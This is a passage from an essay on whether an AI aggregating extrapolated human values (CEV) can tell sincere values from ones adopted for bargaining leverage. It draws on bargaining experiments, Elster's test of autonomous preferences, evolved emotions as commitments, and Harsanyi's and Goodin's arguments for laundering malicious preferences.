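Real people do gain from delegates and commitments, though often less than theory predicts. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let players in an ultimatum game send a delegate. Proposers who did got a larger share. When a responder sent a delegate whose instructions the proposer couldn't see, the responder's share fell, because proposers expected the delegate to accept low offers. When proposers could see the delegate's incentives, responders gained too. This fits the theory that hidden preferences give no bargaining power.

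*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) found more restraint. Participants played the owners of two competing firms, and each owner chose how to pay a manager. One contract rewarded profit, and the other added a bonus for sales, which should make the manager more aggressive and the rival more cautious. Owners rarely chose the bonus, although theory predicts that both will choose it and both will earn less as a result. They were right to avoid it, because the managers didn't play as theory predicted when only one of them had the bonus, and an aggressive stance gains little if the other side doesn't back down.

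The closest experiment to Ruth and Amir's game is in Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025). In it, 288 students at a German university played 16 rounds of the ultimatum game, splitting 12 euros with a new partner each round. If the responder rejected an offer, the proposer still got 2 euros. In one version, responders could first bind themselves to refuse anything below a chosen amount. A purely selfish responder should demand 10 euros, which leaves the proposer with the same 2 euros as a rejection, but nobody did. Across this version and another in which both players could bind themselves, responders' commitments averaged about 6.4 euros.

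When both players could commit, nearly all of them ended up demanding 5 or 6 euros. By the last round, they were about 26 percentage points more likely to reach an agreement than players who couldn't commit at all. So being able to make binding demands didn't lead to the failed agreements expected in a commitment race. Responders did use their power to commit, though, and earned on average 1.24 euros more than in the ordinary ultimatum game.

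Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain these results. If so, idealized people might hold back for the same reasons, provided they still have those motives after extrapolation. But the students had advantages that Ruth and Amir lack. They could easily find an equal split of 12 euros, whereas different people could defend 1% or 80% of the universe as a starting point. The students could also learn from earlier rounds, and none of them could change what they wanted. Even if most people hold back, that isn't enough to protect a parliament in which one person can take 80% of the future.

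Researchers have started to run similar experiments with AI agents. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), self-interested language-model agents bargain over several resources and can write binding contracts, in forms ranging from formal code-like terms to ordinary language. The agents did badly when their positions were unequal, the kind of situation where commitments give one side an advantage.

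Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told some agents what their negotiating partners wanted. The agents understood this information and used it early in their reasoning, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. They made concessions on what the partner valued without asking for what they valued themselves, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. An agent like this would fail to get Ruth's 80% because it wouldn't notice that it could, whereas an idealized person could only pass up the same gain on purpose.

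## Whether a strategic value can be told from a sincere one

If some idealized people would take the gain anyway, an AI built to disregard strategic stances has to recognize such stances, which is hard once someone has really changed. Suppose Vera has always hated everyone else, for no ulterior reason, and happens to have exactly the values v that Ruth chose for herself, including the value of 1/80 for a wild universe. Both women want hell for its own sake, both would accept 80% of the universe instead, and the aggregation rule gives F(v, w) for either of them. Economists call this an identification problem, because different histories lead to the same data. To treat Ruth and Vera differently, the AI has to consider how they came to have their values.

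Motives are easier to tell apart before anyone's values have changed. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, compare three imaginary bombers. One thinks an attack will provide for his family, one is outraged and wants revenge, and one has recorded a video announcing his plan and would face ostracism if he backed out. Another way to provide for his family might dissuade the first man, but it wouldn't satisfy the second. Similarly, before Ruth redesigned herself, she would have accepted a kinder way to get her wilderness. Afterwards, she would respond to any offer just as Vera would.

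Fessler and Quintelier also give everyday examples of people who develop real desires through tactical choices, such as a teenager who starts smoking to look fashionable and becomes dependent on nicotine.

Ruth's values alone might look suspicious, because her 1/80 is close to 1/100, the point below which no harmless deal would satisfy her, as though she had calculated how much she could ask for. But she could choose 1/70 instead and still get 70% of the universe, which is worth 0.85 to her original self instead of 0.9. Among billions of people, a few like Vera might also have suspicious values by accident.

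The AI would be running the extrapolation, so it could observe Ruth's decision instead of guessing from such clues. But it would still need a rule for which parts of her history count against her.

### How far back to look

In 2011, a few commenters on *CEV-inspired models* discussed what this rule might be. One suspected that every scheme gives people a reason to change their values unless it considers the causal origins of those values. Another liked this idea but asked how far back the AI should go, and whether, for example, a child should benefit if a parent had genetically altered the child's values in the womb.

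One participant replied that the AI should go back only far enough to understand one kind of influence. It would check whether a person holds certain values because someone expects a large benefit if the AI finds them in that person's mind. The AI would count a grudge left over from a childhood quarrel, even if it happened to bring leverage, but not a grudge taken up for the leverage. The participant admitted that it was unclear who was supposed to benefit and who was supposed to expect the benefit.

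We can turn the filter based on what Owen would have done without leverage into an exact test, though this version is a reconstruction. Let v₀ be the values a person would have had if everybody had expected the same benefit from every possible set of values. The AI accepts the person's values v as sincere if they equal v₀, and otherwise uses v₀.

The philosopher Jon Elster faced a similar problem in "Sour grapes", in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He wrote about people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. Elster thought that we can't recognize such preferences just by looking at them, and he had no complete definition of an autonomous preference. But he tentatively proposed comparing what people prefer when different options are open to them. If their preferences are autonomous, a change in options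 may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it shouldn't reverse a preference. For example, a free man might prefer freedom to being a prisoner in a concentration camp, and being a prisoner to being a guard. If he came to prefer being a guard to being free once he was in the camp, Elster would doubt that the new preference was autonomous.

To apply this to CEV, we could compare what people prefer under different aggregation rules. Ruth fails because she prefers heaven to hell when hatred gains her nothing, but hell to heaven when hatred gains her most of the universe. Ines passes because when she stops caring about anything except forest, she becomes indifferent about everything else, but none of her preferences reverses. A man who becomes risk-neutral to do better in Nash bargaining also passes, because he still prefers larger shares to smaller ones.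 To detect changes like these, the AI would have to compare people's full utilities, as the test with v₀ does, and not just their rankings.

Elster's essay also suggests that autonomy is the wrong reason to reject strategic values. He objected to the fox's change of heart because it happens without the fox's awareness. He did not object to people deliberately shaping their own desires, as the Stoics recommended. By this standard, Ruth's hatred may be more autonomous than Vera's, since Ruth chose hers knowingly. Anyone who wants to discount Ruth's hatred needs a different reason, such as that it takes unfair advantage of other people.

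### Four cases

The test works well for a calculated convert like Owen. He had no other reason to visit the clinic, so v₀ is kind. But suppose he has since spent 20 years among people who share his hatred and married one of them. Without the clinic he would have had a different marriage and different friends, so the AI would be extrapolating a man whom the real Owen might not recognize.

Lena's case is like the one about the womb. Her parents wanted their family to have a larger share of the future, so before she was born they paid for genetic changes that would make her hate strangers. Lena has never heard of CEV. If only her own expectations matter, she passes the test, and parents can gain bargaining power by altering their children. If her parents' expectations matter too, Lena loses her say because of something they did, and v₀ describes the daughter they would otherwise have had. After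 a large enough change, that daughter might be a different person, in which case the AI would be replacing Lena's wishes with a stranger's.

In other cases, nobody adopts a value because of what they expect from the AI. Suppose several movements once wanted to keep the Moon untouched. Most compromised with mining companies and gradually disappeared. One refused every offer, so the companies gave way to it, and its victories attracted recruits. It now has a million sincere members, none of whom has thought about leverage. The test leaves their views unchanged, because expectations about the AI played no part in forming them. If the AI instead imagined a history in which stubbornness had brought no actual benefit, most of the members would hold other views.

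The 2011 proposal concerns only the benefit of having one's values read, so it would accept the movement. But something similar could happen inside CEV if the AI simulates people growing up together, as Yudkowsky's 2004 essay describes. Stubborn groups could grow by winning concessions from people who anticipated the aggregation. Each new member might be sincere, even though the aggregation rule was the reason there were so many.

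In the last case, someone adopts a stance partly from conviction. During the extrapolation, Tomas encounters arguments that people who have done great wrongs deserve to suffer, and he notices that wanting this would give him leverage. If the arguments alone would have persuaded him, he passes the test, even if the leverage alone would also have been enough. If the arguments would have led him to favor only mild punishments, and leverage made him favor severe ones, v₀ includes only his support for mild punishments. The AI doesn't have to decide which was his real reason.

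Leverage could also have influenced how Tomas thought about the arguments. Once he noticed it, he might have spent a year on the case for punishment and an afternoon on the case against. Elster points out that a belief can come from wishful thinking even when the believer has good reasons for it, because those reasons may not be why he believes it. So the AI has to rerun Tomas's reflection from before he noticed the leverage, rather than just ask him whether he finds the arguments convincing.

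This test is much easier to run on Tomas than on Owen. To test Owen, the AI must simulate an alternative history of the world, but to test Tomas, it could repeat the extrapolation it was already running, tell people about a different rule, and compare the results. The test is therefore most practical for stances that idealized people adopt during the extrapolation, which a filter on starting values can't remove.

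However, Ruth might expect the AI to run her twice and resolve to become hateful whatever rule it tells her about. Both runs would then give the same values, so she would pass as sincere. If the second rule is only a test, she loses nothing by doing this. To give her something to lose, the AI would have to use that rule some of the time. Suppose the second rule is a lottery with no bargaining. By the same arithmetic as before, becoming hateful in both runs would benefit her only if the chance that the AI used the parliament was above about 72%. The AI would therefore have to hold the lottery at least 28% of the time, and each time it did, a sincere fanatic might win.

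### Emotions that evolved as commitments

One participant in the 2011 discussion objected to judging values by their causal origins because "there's evolution". Natural selection may have given people some of their values because those values improved their position with others. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank modelled tastes that exist because they bind people to actions that will later seem unattractive. If you blush when you lie, for example, you may embarrass yourself, but others have more reason to trust you. According to Jason Collins's *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), a review of Frank's 1988 book, Frank thinks that guilt and anger work in a similar way. Guilt keeps people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.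 Jack Hirshleifer developed a related idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987).

Toughness in negotiation may have evolved for the same reason. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) begins with evidence that people enter a tough state of mind when they have to make a stand against someone. An opponent who can see this will adjust to it, which may leave the tough bargainer better off. Heifetz and Segev found that a population ends up moderately tough under one class of bargaining rules.

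Other models give mixed results. In one bargaining game in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003), toughness survives even though it can waste almost everything the players have to share. In the ultimatum game, toughness dies out unless proposers can directly observe that a responder is committed to rejecting low offers.

Anger seems to help people bargain. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), proposers in an ultimatum game saw a responder's face along with a written demand. When the demand was for 70% of the money, they offered more if the face was angry than if it was neutral. The expression made no difference when the demand was for an equal split, which was credible anyway. *Credible Threats* (2025) uses anger and frustration to explain how people can make believable threats, an ability that Schelling had taken for granted.

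None of this proves that these emotions evolved because they worked as commitments. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory relies on a version of Gauthier's constrained maximization, which has faced severe criticism, and asks how much of the theory survives without it. But if Frank is even partly right, a strict filter on origins would remove a lot. A woman might spend more on suing an employer who cheated her than she could ever win back. If the AI imagined a history in which anger had never influenced anyone, she might not care enough to sue. She might also lack guilt, and so be less trustworthy. Her v₀ probably would not describe a human being.

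Supporters of the filter can reply that no ancestor expected an AI to read anyone's values, so the 2011 proposal doesn't filter out evolved emotions. But they will then struggle to explain why an inherited hatred should count fully and Ruth's shouldn't count at all, when both exist because hatred makes other people give way. They might say that Ruth gives herself an unfair advantage, while evolution gave everyone roughly the same emotions, although some people are born much angrier than others.

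Evolved toughness also makes it harder to keep strategy out by deleting strategic thoughts. If an idealized person learned that delegates would be bargaining over her wishes, she might become less willing to compromise, as people do when they make a stand. The bargaining would have made her tougher, but the AI would find no strategic thought to delete.

### Judging values by their content

The AI could avoid the question of origins by excluding certain values however people acquired them. The economist John Harsanyi defended this approach in another essay in Sen and Williams's collection. He thought that society should try to satisfy people's "true preferences", the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the best state of mind for rational choice. These are close to the preferences CEV is meant to identify. Although he held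 that a person's own preferences are the final standard of what is good for that person, he thought society should ignore sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even where these were among someone's true preferences.

Harsanyi's reason was that our moral commitments to other people come from goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but their malicious wishes don't count. An AI that followed Harsanyi would ignore the wish for hell from Ruth, Vera and Lena alike, without having to ask where it came from.

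The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering". In *Laundering preferences*, a 1986 chapter reprinted in his *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), he distinguishes filters on inputs, which exclude certain preferences from a decision, from filters on outputs, which forbid certain results. Legal rights usually work on outputs. A right not to be sent to hell wouldn't stop Ruth if it applied only to the final decision, because her plan sends nobody there. It would have to apply to the pretended lottery too. Goodin adds that when a rule forbids an outcome from the start, perverse preferences can still influence how people choose among the remaining options. For example, someone who couldn't have others punished might try to deprive them of whatever they enjoyed.

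Goodin tried to use people's own preferences to justify as much laundering as possible. If someone wishes they didn't have a desire, ignoring it respects what they want. But Vera and the redesigned Ruth may both be content with their hatred. People may also agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else does. Ruth and Amir might accept this to avoid a clash, but if Ruth were the only strategist, she would lose by agreeing.

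Goodin's more ingenious argument is that a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognizes the man's greater dignity. The sadist therefore has an implicit preference that public policy respect people's dignity, and a government can act on this instead of on the sadist's cruel demands. At most, this works for people who enjoy humiliating others, and George's wish about heretics doesn't come from such enjoyment. Goodin accepts that we may want to exclude more than people's own preferences can justify, and that we would then have to appeal to independent ideals.

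Appealing to such ideals means writing the builders' own moral principles into the AI, which CEV was supposed to avoid. If the AI ignores Vera's wish because the wish is malicious, it overrides a value she holds sincerely and has kept after reflection. A believer who thinks heretics deserve punishment would reject Harsanyi's premise that morality rests on goodwill. Harsanyi's list may also exclude too much, because it rules out resentment, which the woman whose employer cheated her might feel as well. He acknowledged that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward.

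Defenders of laundering can answer that the AI would let Vera keep her wish and only decline to act on it. Goodin argues that a government disrespects the people a degrading preference is about just by counting it, even if they never suffer for it. This is a good reason to ignore Vera's hatred, but it is a moral reason, and the builders would have to admit that they were relying on one. Laundering also does nothing about Ines and Sol, and neither does Cederborg's rule on wishes about others.

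### What would settle the dispute

Judging values by their origins requires v₀ to be stable. The AI could test this by imagining many slightly different histories in which leverage played no part. If Owen turned out kind in nearly all of them, the AI would have good grounds for treating his hatred as strategic. If he turned out kind in some and cruel in others, there might be no fact about what he would sincerely have wanted. Supporters also need a reason to count some influences on a person's values, such as scheming parents, but not others, such as natural selection.

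Judging values by their content requires a definition of malice that people would accept before knowing whose wishes it would exclude. The definition would have to cover George but not the cheated employee, and leave strategists no permitted value that would bring nearly as much leverage as a malicious one. If well-informed people still disagreed about where to draw the line, the builders would have to draw it.

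The choice between the two approaches also depends on how many people are like Ruth and how many are like Vera. If most extreme values disappear when the AI reruns the extrapolation without the reward, a test of origins would remove most of the danger and override few sincere convictions. If most remain, that test would leave the parliament almost as exposed as before, and only judging the content of values or changing the rule could protect it.
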